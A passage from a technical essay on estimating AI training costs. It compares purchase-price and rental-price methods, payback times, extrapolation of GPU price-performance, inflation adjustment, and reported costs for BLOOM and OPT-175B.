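Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that in August 2026 the hourly price of an H100 on a five-year contract was 59.8% of the price on a one-month contract. These prices are analysts' estimates, and customers can't necessarily rent at them. Applying this ratio to $3.08 gives a discounted rent of $1.84 an hour.

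| Price of an H100 | Rent per hour | Inferred replacement time |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing cost, $3,320 | On-demand, $3.08 | 45 days |
| Manufacturing cost, $3,320 | Discounted, $1.84 | 75 days |
| Retail price, $30,000 | On-demand, $3.08 | 1.1 years |
| Retail price, $30,000 | Discounted, $1.84 | 1.9 years |

The longest of these is close to the two years that Cottier assumed, but the agreement doesn't support his assumption, because it depends on a discount from 2026 and the result would be different in a year with different rents.

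No developer replaces its GPUs within 45 days, so 45 days is a valid lower bound on replacement time, but it is too low to be of much use.

### How the price cancels

The purchase-price formula contains a price of its own, so an analyst who infers the replacement time uses a price twice. Call the price in the original formula price A, and the price in the replacement time price B:

FLOP/$ = peak throughput × utilization × replacement time ÷ price A

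replacement time = price B ÷ rental price

Substituting the second line into the first gives:

FLOP/$ = (peak throughput × utilization ÷ rental price) × (price B ÷ price A)

The first bracketed term is the rental-price method. If price A equals price B, the second bracketed term equals one, and the chip's price no longer affects the answer.

With the manufacturing cost in both places, the H100's replacement time is 1,078 hours. Then:

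989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.35 × 1,078 hours × 3,600 ÷ $3,320 = 4.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/$

The rental-price method gives the same number without mentioning $3,320:

989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.35 × 3,600 ÷ $3.08 = 4.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/$

A retail price of $30,000 in both places would also give 4.0 × 10¹⁷, and so would a price of one dollar.

Applying both extensions can turn an intended lower bound into an upper bound. Cottier introduced manufacturing cost to get a lower bound on training cost, and he also allowed it in the formula for replacement time. With on-demand rent, the two extensions together reduce to the rental-price method at on-demand prices, which he recommended as an upper bound. For the run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the result is $2.47 million, 16 times the $0.15 million that the manufacturing cost gives with a two-year replacement time.

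A low purchase price makes the run cheaper, but a short replacement time makes it more expensive because the price is spread over fewer hours. A lower bound on cost therefore requires a long replacement time, and Cottier's lower bound on replacement time belongs in an upper bound on cost.

### The direction of each combination

The algebra also gives a shortcut for cost:

training cost = chip-hours × rental price × (price A ÷ price B)

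If price A is the manufacturing cost and price B the retail price, A divided by B is one minus NVIDIA's gross margin. The calculation then amounts to removing NVIDIA's margin from the entire rental cost of the run, including the part that pays for electricity and staff.

The table below applies the possible combinations to the run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s. Compute and utilization are the same in every row.

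| Price A | Replacement time | Length | Cost of the run | Bound on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing cost | Fixed at the top of Cottier's range | 4 years | $0.08 million | Lower |
| Manufacturing cost | Retail price ÷ discounted rent | 1.9 years | $0.16 million | Probably lower |
| Manufacturing cost | Retail price ÷ on-demand rent | 1.1 years | $0.27 million | Lower for most developers |
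| Retail price | Fixed at Cottier's assumption | 2 years | $1.37 million | Neither |
| Any | The same price ÷ discounted rent | Cancels | $1.48 million | Neither |
| Any | The same price ÷ on-demand rent | Cancels | $2.47 million | Upper |
| Retail price | Manufacturing cost ÷ on-demand rent | 45 days | $22.3 million | Upper, but far too high |

The two rows marked "neither" are still useful as point estimates. The estimated cost is $1.37 million for a developer who buys GPUs at retail, not counting servers and electricity, and $1.48 million for a customer with a long contract.

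The last row combines the retail price with Cottier's lower bound on replacement time. It assumes that the developer pays $30,000 for a GPU and discards it after six and a half weeks. The resulting $22.3 million is an upper bound, but on-demand rent gives a much tighter one.

The second and third rows are less reliable than they look, because they are based on the assumption that a cloud company replaces a GPU as soon as it has earned back the purchase price. GPUs usually stay in use for longer, which lowers their cost per hour.

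### Payback time and service life

Dividing a chip's purchase price by its rental price gives the payback time, which is how long the owner would have to rent out the chip, with no idle hours and no expenses, to collect its purchase price. An owner who plans to make money needs the chip's service life, the time it stays in use, to be longer than the payback time, but the payback time alone doesn't show how much longer.

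Gross rent also has to cover more than the chip. Servers and networking raise the equipment cost of a $30,000 H100 to about $60,600. If customers rent the GPU 80% of the time at $3.08 an hour, the owner needs 2.8 years to recover that amount, compared with the simple payback of 1.1 years. Electricity and staff would lengthen this further.

Old chips show how much longer a GPU's service life can be than its payback period. According to Ornn, the share of on-demand providers' listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74% in March 2026 to 90% in September, while the spot price rose by 20%. Ornn estimates the price of a five-year A100 contract starting in September 2026 at 80% of the one-month price, even though the contract would end more than 11 years after NVIDIA announced the chip. Ornn sells data on this market, but its figures for the share rented come from observed rentals.

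Ornn's figures also reveal a flaw in using discounted rent to find the upper end of replacement time:

| GPU | Five-year price as a share of the one-month price | Effect on inferred replacement time |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80% | 1.2 times as long |
| H100 | 60% | 1.7 times as long |
| B200 | 54% | 1.9 times as long |
| H200 | 44% | 2.3 times as long |

The discount on a long contract partly reflects expected future rents. If cloud companies don't expect a chip's rent to fall much, they have less reason to offer a discount, so the chip's price divided by its discounted rent is lower. The inferred replacement time can therefore be shorter for a chip that people expect to stay useful than for one they expect to lose value quickly, when it should be longer.

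Contract length alone can change the payback period by a factor of four. In October 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion to build and put its revenue at $40 billion a year, which implies a payback period of 15 months. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares Huang's revenue figure with the contracts that data-centre companies have disclosed. The last column below divides Huang's building cost, $50 million per megawatt, by the revenue from each contract.

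| Contract | Revenue per megawatt per year | Payback |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, three to six months | About $40 million | 1.3 years |
| IREN, three years | Over $20 million | Under 2.5 years |
| IREN and NVIDIA, five years | $18.2 million to $18.7 million | 2.7 years |
| Nscale, five years (average) | $13.45 million | 3.7 years |
| IREN and Microsoft, five years | $9.7 million | 5.2 years |

These contracts aren't perfectly comparable. The one between IREN and NVIDIA, for example, counts only the power the computing equipment uses. But no plausible correction would make the payback times equal, and their differences have little to do with how long the hardware lasts.

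### Payback on a B200 in December 2026

In early December 2026, a B200 rented for $6.62 to $8.92 an hour, according to indexes. At those rates, a payback time of about nine months is reasonable only if the equipment costs between $43,500 and $58,600 per GPU, which depends on what the analyst includes in the price.

| What the price covers | Price per GPU | Payback at $6.62 an hour | Payback at $8.92 an hour |
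|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, low price | $30,000 | 6.2 months | 4.6 months |
| Chip, high price | $40,000 | 8.3 months | 6.1 months |
| Share of an eight-GPU server | $75,000 | 15.5 months | 11.5 months |
| Share of a server and network | $92,000 | 19 months | 14 months |

Rental income covers the price of the chip alone in less than nine months. Nine months is therefore close to the payback time for an expensive chip at the lowest rent, but it is too short for a working cluster, whose owner also has to buy the servers.

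NVIDIA also sells a version of these chips in racks of 72, under the name GB200 NVL72. *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* by Wing gives a price of about $3 million per rack, or about $41,700 per GPU including its share of the rack. Wing lists GB200 rents from $10.50 an hour, and at that rate the rent would equal the purchase price after 5.4 months. Using the lowest B200 rent instead gives 8.6 months, but that rent is for a different product.

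Other evidence also suggests that payback could take less than a year in 2026. According to SemiAnalysis, few neoclouds still offered one-year contracts, and some demanded up to the full value of the contract in advance. Neoclouds could set the advance payment high enough to cover the whole cost of building the cluster. The customer would then pay for the cluster within a year, but the neocloud would still own it when the contract ended and could rent it out again. Replacing the assumed two years with a one-year payback would treat the hardware as worthless after one year.

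The B200's payback time also changed quickly. In spring 2026 its rent was $3.68 an hour on one index, so a $40,000 chip would take 15 months to pay back its price. By December, higher rents had cut that to between six and eight months. An analyst who used payback time as replacement time would have concluded that B200s were wearing out twice as fast, even though the shortage that raised rents also gave owners a reason to keep their chips longer.

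### Conditions for a lower bound

Manufacturing cost gives a lower bound only if the assumed replacement time is at least as long as the developer's own. Payback time is too short, as the A100 shows. Four years, the top of Cottier's range, is safer but may still be too short for owners who keep chips for six or seven years at high occupancy.

For a lower bound, the manufacturing cost must not be overestimated. NVIDIA doesn't publish it, so the safe choice is the lowest credible estimate, or the highest credible margin if the analyst starts from a retail price. The formula also leaves out resale. In a shortage, the resale price could exceed the manufacturing cost, and a chip maker's net spending on the hardware might then be negative.

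A lower bound that covers only the chip omits costs that every developer has to pay. The bound is still valid, because including these costs could only raise the total, but omitting them makes it much weaker. Fortune (2026) reports NVIDIA's estimate that a gigawatt of infrastructure costs $50 billion to $60 billion in total. A rack of 72 of NVIDIA's recent GPUs draws 132 to 140 kilowatts, so a gigawatt can power roughly 500,000 GPUs once cooling is included. The total is therefore $100,000 to $120,000 per GPU, compared with the B200's manufacturing cost of $6,400.

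Rent includes these costs, so the gap between a chip-only floor and an upper bound based on rent isn't all profit. For the run on H100s, the gap can be narrowed by using the manufacturing cost of the whole cluster and adding electricity. Suppose each H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws one kilowatt at nine cents per kilowatt-hour:

| Lower bound with a four-year replacement time | Cost of the run |
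|---|---|
| Chip only | $0.08 million |
| Chip, server and network | $0.20 million |
| Chip, server, network and electricity | $0.27 million |

The last figure is more than three times the chip-only bound but only 11% of the $2.47 million cost at on-demand rent. It happens to match the $0.27 million obtained by removing NVIDIA's margin from the on-demand rent. A company that makes its own chips and keeps them for more than four years could train for less, so the shortcut gives a safe lower bound only for developers who buy or rent chips from others.

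### Conditions for an upper bound

The on-demand rental price gives an upper bound on cost if the developer could not have paid more per chip-hour. Cottier pointed out that Google presumably still made a profit at its 55% discount, so its own cost would be less than 45% of the on-demand price. He also set cloud companies' profit margin at 67%, which would make rented compute three times as expensive as compute on a developer's own hardware.

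Cottier and colleagues asked cloud companies for quotes and found that these could be well below public prices. They concluded that the public price for a three-year commitment was closest to what a developer would pay, even for a shorter contract, and used it as their default. An analyst should use the same price for a best estimate, but the higher on-demand price for an upper bound on cost.

On-demand rent is not an upper bound on cost for developers who buy GPUs at full price and replace them early. An H100 with its share of the server and network costs $60,600 at retail, plus nine cents an hour for electricity. At an on-demand rent of $3.08 an hour, the owner has to use the chip for about 2.3 years before owning it costs less per hour than renting. One breakdown of an H100 server suggests a smaller allowance for the server, which would shorten this to about two years.

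Such a developer would have done better to rent, but may not have known it when buying. The developer paid a fixed price for the hardware, and rents may have fallen since. The upper bound is therefore safest when it uses a rent from around the time the developer obtained the hardware. Applying a present-day rent to an earlier year adds another source of error.

### Uncertain compute and utilization

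Every cost in the tables above is calculated as if training compute and utilization were known, but both are estimates. A bound on price gives a bound on cost only if training compute and utilization are also bounded.

Using the extremes of Cottier's ranges for both lowers the chip-only lower bound on the cost of the H100 run from $76,000 to $22,000 and raises the upper bound from $2.47 million to $17.3 million. The upper bound is then almost 800 times the lower bound.

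A range this wide almost certainly contains the true cost, but its endpoints assume that every input is at its extreme at once. For his purchase-price estimates, Cottier gave price, compute and replacement time 90% intervals of a factor of two either way, and utilization a 90% interval of 10% to 60%. Multiplying the extremes together would put the true cost between 0.07 and 28 times the estimate. He instead drew 10,000 random combinations of the inputs, and 90% of the results fell between 0.2 and 5 times the estimate.

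In 2024 Cottier and colleagues did the same for their more detailed estimates and got a 90% interval of 0.3 to 4 times for GPUs. The interval for TPUs was wider, at 0.2 to 5 times, because TPU prices are so uncertain.

Sampling gives a probable range, and the true cost can lie outside it. It works only if the errors are independent. Copying a sparse peak throughput from NVIDIA's specification, for example, would shift all 10,000 samples in the same direction. Sampling also doesn't correct a replacement time inferred from the wrong price. If the analyst uses the same price to infer the replacement time and to calculate the cost, varying that price has no effect on the result, and the simulation will make the cost look more certain than the prices used to estimate it.

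## Carrying a present FLOP-per-dollar value back to an earlier year

A GPU's current rental price is easy to find, but its rental price in the year of a training run often isn't. To get around this, Cottier suggested in a 2023 report for Epoch AI that analysts calculate FLOP/$ from a present rental price, then reduce it to allow for the improvement in hardware since the run.

### The extrapolation formula

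past FLOP/$ = present FLOP/$ × 10^(−growth rate × years)

The growth rate is in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year. At 0.12 OOMs per year, FLOP/$ rises 1.32-fold in one year, fourfold in five years and 16-fold in ten. Estimated costs in an earlier year are higher by the same factor, so a run that costs $1 million on chips rented today would have cost about $4 million five years ago.

This calculation doesn't need a historical price or the name of the chip, so it works even for the 46 of 124 systems in Cottier's dataset for which he found no specific hardware.

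Cottier counted the years back to the date the developer published the system. Developers agree on a price before then, sometimes long before. If a developer signed its rental contract a year before publication, counting back only to publication makes the estimated cost 24% too low.

### What has to stay constant

Researchers have measured the growth of price-performance much more often than the growth of rental FLOP/$. Cottier assumed that the two differ only by a constant factor, in which case they grow at the same rate. Dividing the rental-price formula by price-performance gives that factor:

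FLOP/$ ÷ price-performance = utilization × purchase price ÷ rental price per unit of time

The right side is utilization multiplied by payback time, so the assumption holds if that product is the same in both years.

Payback time can change quickly, even for the same chip. Silicon Data's index of H100 rents rose by about 57% in the year to November 2026, from $1.96 to $3.08 an hour. If an H100 cost $30,000 at both dates, its payback time, which was assumed to be constant, fell by more than a third, from 21 months to 13.

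Utilization can change too. Analysts tend to use one default, such as 35%, for both years, which hides any difference between them.

### How fast price-performance improves

In 2022 Epoch AI fitted growth rates to the price-performance of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Cottier and colleagues used a later Epoch AI estimate of 0.14 OOMs per year for machine-learning GPUs. The last column below applies each rate to the six and a half years between GPT-3's publication in May 2020 and November 2026.

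| GPUs | Number format | OOMs per year | Range | Improvement over 6.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 470 | FP32 | 0.122 | 0.111–0.134 | 6.2 times |
| 91 with 16-bit data | FP16 | 0.131 | 0.083–0.179 | 7.1 times |
| 26 used in machine learning | FP32 | 0.146 | 0.096–0.195 | 8.9 times |
| 57 with the best price-performance in a given month | FP32 | 0.102 | 0.085–0.118 | 4.6 times |
| Machine learning, later estimate | FP32 | 0.14 | 0.10–0.18 | 8.1 times |

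The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, except for the last, which is a 90% interval.

Epoch AI preferred the rate for all GPUs, at which price-performance doubles about every two and a half years. The rate for machine-learning GPUs was higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and Epoch AI suspected that it arose partly because laboratories had moved to better chips over time. Epoch AI considered a doubling time below two years or above three implausible, which limits the rate to between 0.10 and 0.15 OOMs per year.

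Other researchers have used rates outside those limits. Earlier GPU studies that Epoch AI reviewed found rates from 0.07 to 0.20 OOMs per year, though often from small samples. One rate, 0.16 for a type of 16-bit arithmetic, came from nine data points. Lohn and Musser's 2022 report *AI and Compute*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used a median doubling time of four years, or 0.08 OOMs per year.

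A small difference in the rate matters more the further back the extrapolation goes. Cottier and colleagues used the same kind of extrapolation from the H100 to estimate what it cost to make Google's first TPU, which came out more than seven years earlier. At 0.14 OOMs per year, a given speed cost 10.7 times as much at the earlier date. Across the 90% interval for the rate, that factor ranges from 5.4 to 21.

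Almost all of these rates are for FP32, so they leave out the gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats, which Cottier and colleagues did not estimate. The newer data in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also uses FP32, even though it covers only GPUs designed for machine learning or used to train large models.

### When the result is still an upper bound on cost

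The upper bound relies on the discount that developers usually get from on-demand prices. After extrapolation, that discount also has to make up for any error in the growth rate. Leaving aside errors in compute and utilization:

estimated cost ÷ true cost = markup × assumed improvement ÷ actual improvement

The markup is the on-demand price in the year of the run divided by what the developer paid. The assumed improvement is 10^(growth rate × years), and the actual improvement is how many times higher on-demand FLOP/$ became over those years. The estimate is an upper bound if the ratio is at least one, which requires:

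actual improvement ÷ assumed improvement ≤ markup

The same condition in terms of growth rates is:

(actual rate − assumed rate) × years ≤ log₁₀(markup)

The left side grows with every year of extrapolation while the right side stays the same, so an assumed rate that is too low will eventually offset any markup.

Assuming a low growth rate makes the past FLOP/$ higher and the past cost lower, so it risks underestimating that cost. Over six and a half years, Lohn and Musser's 0.08 OOMs per year raises the cost only 3.3-fold, while 0.18 raises it 15-fold. An upper bound on the cost therefore requires a rate near the top of the plausible range.

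The markup isn't guaranteed either. In 2022 Google Cloud discounted GPUs by 37% to 65% for customers who committed to a term. But during the shortage of spring 2026, long contracts weren't always cheaper than on-demand rental, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), because some companies paid extra to secure future capacity. If the training run took place during a similar shortage, the markup may have been close to one, in which case it wouldn't offset an error in the growth rate.

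### A test from the K80 to the A100

NVIDIA's K80 cost $5,000 when it came out in November 2014, and the A100 cost $15,000 in May 2020. With the K80's FP32 peak and the A100's 16-bit peak, their price-performance was:

K80: 8 × 10¹² FLOP/s ÷ $5,000 = 1.6 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar

A100: 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s ÷ $15,000 = 2.1 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar

Price-performance rose 13-fold in five and a half years, or 0.20 OOMs per year. At 0.12 OOMs per year, it would have risen only 4.6-fold. An analyst who used the slower rate to work back from the A100 to 2014 would get a value about 2.8 times too high, and a cost too low by the same factor.

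If rental FLOP/$ rose as fast as price-performance did, the markup would have to be at least 2.8 for the estimate to remain an upper bound. The table shows how long different discounts would have offset an error growing at this rate.

| Discount from the on-demand price | Markup | Years before the bound fails |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 55% | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 65% | 2.9 | 5.5 |

Only the largest of these discounts would have covered the whole period, and only just.

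Number formats and tensor cores more than explain the gap. The A100's FP32 peak without tensor cores, 19.5 TFLOP/s, is 2.4 times the K80's, but the A100 cost three times as much, so its FP32 price-performance was 19% lower. Moving from FP32 to FP16 quadrupled the peak, and using tensor cores quadrupled it again, so price-performance rose 13-fold overall (0.81 × 4 × 4).

The same pattern appears if the period is split by chip, using the prices that Cottier and colleagues collected and $30,000 for the H100.

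| From | To | Years | Actual rise | Rise at 0.12 OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80 (FP32) | P100 (FP16) | 1.6 | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| P100 (FP16) | V100 (FP16, tensor cores) | 1.8 | 3.3 times | 1.6 times |
| V100 (FP16, tensor cores) | A100 (FP16, tensor cores) | 2.1 | 1.9 times | 1.8 times |
| A100 (FP16, tensor cores) | H100 (BF16, tensor cores) | 2.4 | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |

Price-performance grew faster than the trend when NVIDIA changed the number format or added tensor cores. Once it had done both, growth was close to the trend or below it. The assumed rate is therefore more reliable for going back from an H100 to the V100s of 2020 than from an A100 to the K80s of 2014.

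For 2014, using the A100's FP32 peak would make the extrapolated value 5.6 times too low, which gives a valid but very loose upper bound on cost. It would be better to start from a price closer in time to the run, or to use the 0.20 OOMs per year measured between the two chips.

The trend is also smoother than actual changes in FLOP per dollar. NVIDIA released the 32-gigabyte V100 in March 2018 and the A100 in May 2020. Under the formula, FLOP per dollar rises by a factor of 1.8 between those dates, but a developer who used V100s throughout gained only from any fall in their price.

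### H100 rents from 2023 to 2026

A single chip's peak throughput doesn't change, so at constant utilization its FLOP/$ rises only if its rent falls. H100 rents at first fell about as fast as the formula requires.

The midpoint price of longer H100 contracts fell from about $2.98 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.00 in the last quarter of 2024. One-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis. This low is 43% below the 2023 midpoint, close to the 42% fall over two years implied by growth of 0.12 OOMs per year. The match is less exact than these percentages suggest because the contracts differ somewhat in length.

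Carmen Li, the chief executive of Silicon Data, said in theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that prices fell across all chips in 2025. Many people expected H100 rental prices to keep falling as cloud companies installed Blackwell GPUs, which compute at a much lower cost.

Instead, rents rose. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise partly to demand for running AI models, especially open-weight models and agents that work through long tasks. Supply also tightened. Memory prices rose sharply in early 2026, and server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, so some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. AI laboratories renewed their H100 contracts rather than letting the chips return to the market.

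The price of a one-year H100 contract passed $2.00 in late January and reached $2.35 by March, almost 40% above the October low. Some customers renewed contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier. For them, FLOP/$ hadn't improved, whereas under the formula it would have risen 1.7-fold in two years and 2.3-fold in three.

Rents also fluctuated later in the year. Ornn's H100 price rose from $2.69 in early August to $3.28 in early September, as 정 reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). The index of neocloud transactions that EconoTimes cited was $2.74 in mid-October, and Silicon Data's index was $3.08 in November.

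The rise may not last. At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a surplus of computing capacity that had suddenly built up over the previous few weeks. But Phillips found from Silicon Data's figures that GPU rents were still higher than at the start of the year.

### The cost of GPT-3 from present rents

GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP would take about 252,000 chip-hours on H100s at 35% of their dense BF16 peak. An analyst working in November 2025 would have used a rent of $1.96 an hour and gone back five and a half years:

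989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.35 × 3,600 seconds ÷ $1.96 = 6.36 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/$

6.36 × 10¹⁷ × 10^(−0.12 × 5.5) = 1.39 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/$

3.14 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ (1.39 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/$) = $2.3 million

A year later, the rent was $3.08 and the analyst would have gone back six and a half years:

989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.35 × 3,600 seconds ÷ $3.08 = 4.05 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/$

4.05 × 10¹⁷ × 10^(−0.12 × 6.5) = 6.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/$

3.14 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ (6.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/$) = $4.7 million

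The 2026 estimate of the cost of a run that ended in 2020 is 2.07 times the 2025 estimate. Higher rents raised it 1.57-fold, and the formula's assumption of another year of improvement raised it a further 1.32-fold. The two estimates would have agreed if H100 rent had fallen to $1.49.

Estimates from earlier rents were much more stable:

| Date and type of rent | H100 rent per hour | Estimated cost of GPT-3 |
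|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023, longer contracts | $2.98 | $1.9 million |
| Last quarter of 2024, longer contracts | $2.00 | $1.7 million |
| October 2025, one-year contracts | $1.70 | $1.9 million |
| November 2025, Silicon Data's index | $1.96 | $2.3 million |
| March 2026, one-year contracts | $2.35 | $3.0 million |
| November 2026, Silicon Data's index | $3.08 | $4.7 million |

The 2026 shortage made the constant-factor assumption fail for H100s, though an analyst who tested the method only months earlier, in late 2025, could reasonably have concluded that it worked well.

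Changing the chip makes little difference, because rents rose for other GPUs too. The four B200 indexes ranged from $6.62 to $8.92 an hour in late November and early December 2026, and at those rents the same calculation gives $4.4 million to $6.0 million for GPT-3. The B200, though newer, provided about as much BF16 computation per dollar as the H100, or less.

Lambda's 2020 price can be used to check the estimates without assuming a growth rate. At $1.50 an hour for a V100 running at 35% of its 112 TFLOP/s peak, training GPT-3 would have cost $3.3 million. The November 2025 estimate is about a third lower than that, so it isn't an upper bound for a customer who paid Lambda's price. The November 2026 estimate is 40% higher than the Lambda figure.

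Starting from Lambda's 2020 price, I calculate that FLOP/$ grew by 0.15 OOMs per year up to November 2025 and by 0.10 up to November 2026. The assumed rate of 0.12 lies between these. Lambda's price was for a three-year reservation, whereas Silicon Data measures hourly rents at neoclouds. An on-demand price from 2020 would probably have been higher, which would make the measured growth faster.

Payback times explain part of the difference. If a V100 cost $9,030, the price Cottier used, Lambda's rent would have paid for it in about eight months, compared with 21 months for an H100 in November 2025. V100s were therefore more expensive to rent, relative to their purchase price, than the constant-factor assumption implies.

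Silicon Data's index leaves out hyperscalers, and it also isn't the kind of on-demand list price Cottier had in mind for an upper bound. In July 2026, Google Cloud listed H100s at about $11.06 an hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). Replacing $3.08 with that price in the November 2026 calculation raises the cost of GPT-3 to $16.8 million.

List prices can also be out of date. SemiAnalysis explains that posted prices often change only after the contract market does. The date an analyst looked up a list price may therefore not be the right date to count the years from.

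The estimates also depend on the growth rate and utilization. With the $3.08 rent, the 90% interval of 0.10 to 0.18 OOMs per year gives estimates from $3.5 million to $11.5 million. GPT-3's training achieved only about 20% of the V100's peak, and using 20% instead of 35% raises every estimate by 75%, which would bring the November estimates to $3.9 million and $8.2 million.

An analyst who has to extrapolate should therefore calculate the cost using rental prices from several dates and report the range. For an upper bound, it is safest to start from an on-demand price recorded during a shortage and assume a high growth rate and low utilization.

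### Looking up historical prices instead

If a price from the right year exists, the analyst doesn't need to extrapolate. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues used 90 rental prices from a database of 142 historical hardware prices for 24 kinds of chip.

To choose a rental price, they first estimated when the developer obtained the hardware by subtracting the training time and two months for preparation from the publication date. If they didn't know the training time, they used the median of about 33 days. They then took the matching price closest to the estimated date.

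For GPT-3, which took 14.8 days to train, this procedure would require a V100 price from about mid-March 2020. That one recorded price would replace two uncertain inputs, the present rent and the growth rate.

The main weakness is missing data. The database has about six entries per chip, spread over nine years and several providers. When no price matched, Cottier and colleagues used substitutes, such as the price of a similar chip or a price from a different date. They also had to know or guess which chip the developer used, which the extrapolation formula does not require.

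They found that the two-month allowance made little difference, because the prices were sparse and changed slowly. It may matter more for recent runs. Ornn's H100 price rose by 22% in one month in 2026, so an error of a few weeks in the assumed date could change the cost by a fifth.

The database stops in 2023, but contract prices are available for later years. SemiAnalysis has tracked them since 2023 and publishes its index of one-year H100 contracts for free. Most GPU rentals, by value, are under contract rather than on demand.

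Extrapolation is most useful when an analyst knows neither the chip nor a price from the time. If a price exists from within a year or two of the run, it is a better starting point than today's price. Extrapolating over two years changes the result by a factor of 1.6 at 0.10 OOMs per year or 2.3 at 0.18, compared with 10 or 63 over ten years.

### Adjusting for inflation

The growth rate for all 470 GPUs comes from inflation-adjusted prices. Applying it to a November 2026 rental price gives the number of FLOP that one 2026 dollar would have bought in an earlier year. The $4.7 million estimate for GPT-3 is therefore in 2026 dollars, while Lambda's price and Cottier's $1.1 million are in 2020 dollars.

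To convert the result to dollars from the year of the run, the analyst divides it by the factor by which consumer prices have risen since then. If prices rose by 4% a year, $4.7 million in 2026 dollars would be about $3.6 million in 2020 dollars. Alternatively, the analyst can subtract inflation from the growth rate, which gives the same answer. Inflation of 4% a year is 0.017 OOMs, so the growth rate would be 0.103 OOMs per year instead of 0.12. Using both methods would count inflation twice.

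Our World in Data adjusts GPU prices with the US Consumer Price Index, which tracks what households pay for a broad range of goods and services. The index shows what else the money could have bought, though it doesn't measure the price of AI hardware. Adjusting with an index of GPU prices instead would remove the fall in the cost of computing that FLOP/$ is meant to measure.

Inflation also slightly affects the test of the K80 and the A100, which uses unadjusted prices. The K80's 2014 price of $5,000 would be higher in 2020 dollars, so price-performance in constant dollars rose somewhat more than 13-fold.

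## How the estimates compare with reported training costs

To test an estimate of training cost, an analyst needs a run whose developer published both its cost and the amount of compute it used. Such runs are rare. Even chip-hours are hard to find. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) gives them for only 26% of the models in Epoch AI's database, with 15% calculated from the training time and number of chips and another 11% from the training compute and type of chip.

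Cottier and colleagues found two training runs to check their 2024 estimates against, those of BLOOM and OPT-175B. Both are language models about the size of GPT-3, and their developers trained them on A100s.

### BLOOM

The BigScience project trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a supercomputer owned by the French government. Three cost figures are available for the final run, and the last column below shows each one divided by 1,161,261, the chip-hour count that Cottier and colleagues used.

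| Source of the figure | Cost of the final run | Cost per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and energy | $0.8 million to $0.9 million | $0.69 to $0.78 |
| Share of the project's budget | $1.2 million | $1.03 |
| Rental price | $1.99 million | $1.71 |

The amortized estimate is a range only because Cottier and colleagues give it as $0.8 million in one place and $900,000 in another.

The middle figure is inferred from a grant of computing time worth €3 million, which covered the whole project. The final run used 37.24% of the project's energy, and that share of the grant is €1.12 million, or about $1.2 million. The amortized estimate is 25% to 33% below this figure, and the rental estimate is 66% above it.

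The $1.2 million is a weak standard for comparison, though. BigScience did not pay for the computing, because the French agency GENCI donated it, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*. The €3 million is therefore a value assigned to the grant. The calculation also assumes that spending per unit of energy was constant throughout the project. *BLOOM* (2022) attributes the other 63% of the project's emissions to work such as smaller training runs and evaluation. If some of that work ran on older, less efficient chips, the final run's share of the cost would be higher than its share of the energy.

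BigScience also had trouble valuing the computing. BLOOM's web page first put the cost at the equivalent of $7 million to $15 million. In *Training cost estimate*, a project member with the username teven changed this to $2 million to $5 million in cloud computing, including preliminary experiments. Teven explained that the new range was meant to reflect cloud prices at that scale. Taking 37% of the new range gives $0.7 million to $1.9 million for the final run. The amortized estimate falls within this range, and the rental estimate is just above it.

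The number of chip-hours is not known to seven digits of precision. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) gives 1,082,990, which is 7% fewer. The cluster had 384 GPUs and 32 spares, and counting the spares would raise that total to 1.17 million. The spares may explain the difference, but the close match could also be a coincidence.

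Luccioni and colleagues also report how long the computing centre expects to use its equipment: six years at 85% average usage, or 44,676 hours. This allows a second purchase-price estimate with the owner's own replacement time. At $15,000 for an A100, multiplied by 1.66 for the server and 1.23 for the network, each chip costs $30,600:

$30,600 ÷ 44,676 hours = $0.69 per chip-hour

The run's 1.08 million chip-hours then cost $0.74 million. The run used about 690 megawatt-hours of electricity, including the overhead of keeping the cluster on, and at 13 cents per kilowatt-hour this electricity adds $90,000. The total of $0.83 million agrees with the amortized estimate. Both calculations use the same chip price and multipliers, so their agreement supports only the way Cottier and colleagues spread the cost over time.

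### OPT-175B

Meta trained OPT-175B to match GPT-3 and published its engineers' logbook from the run. According to the logbook, the cluster cost $2,500 an hour, which comes to $1.98 million for 793.5 hours of training.

Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, give the number of A100s as 992, so the hourly rate per GPU is:

$2,500 ÷ 992 = $2.52

The run took about 787,000 chip-hours. Cottier and colleagues' rental estimate of $1.5 million equals $1.91 per chip-hour, and their amortized estimate of $0.7 million equals $0.89 per chip-hour. The rental estimate is about 25% below the reported cost, and the amortized estimate is 65% below it. Cottier and colleagues suggest that the cluster may have cost more per hour than its number of GPUs implies, or that the round figure of $2,500 in the log may be too high.

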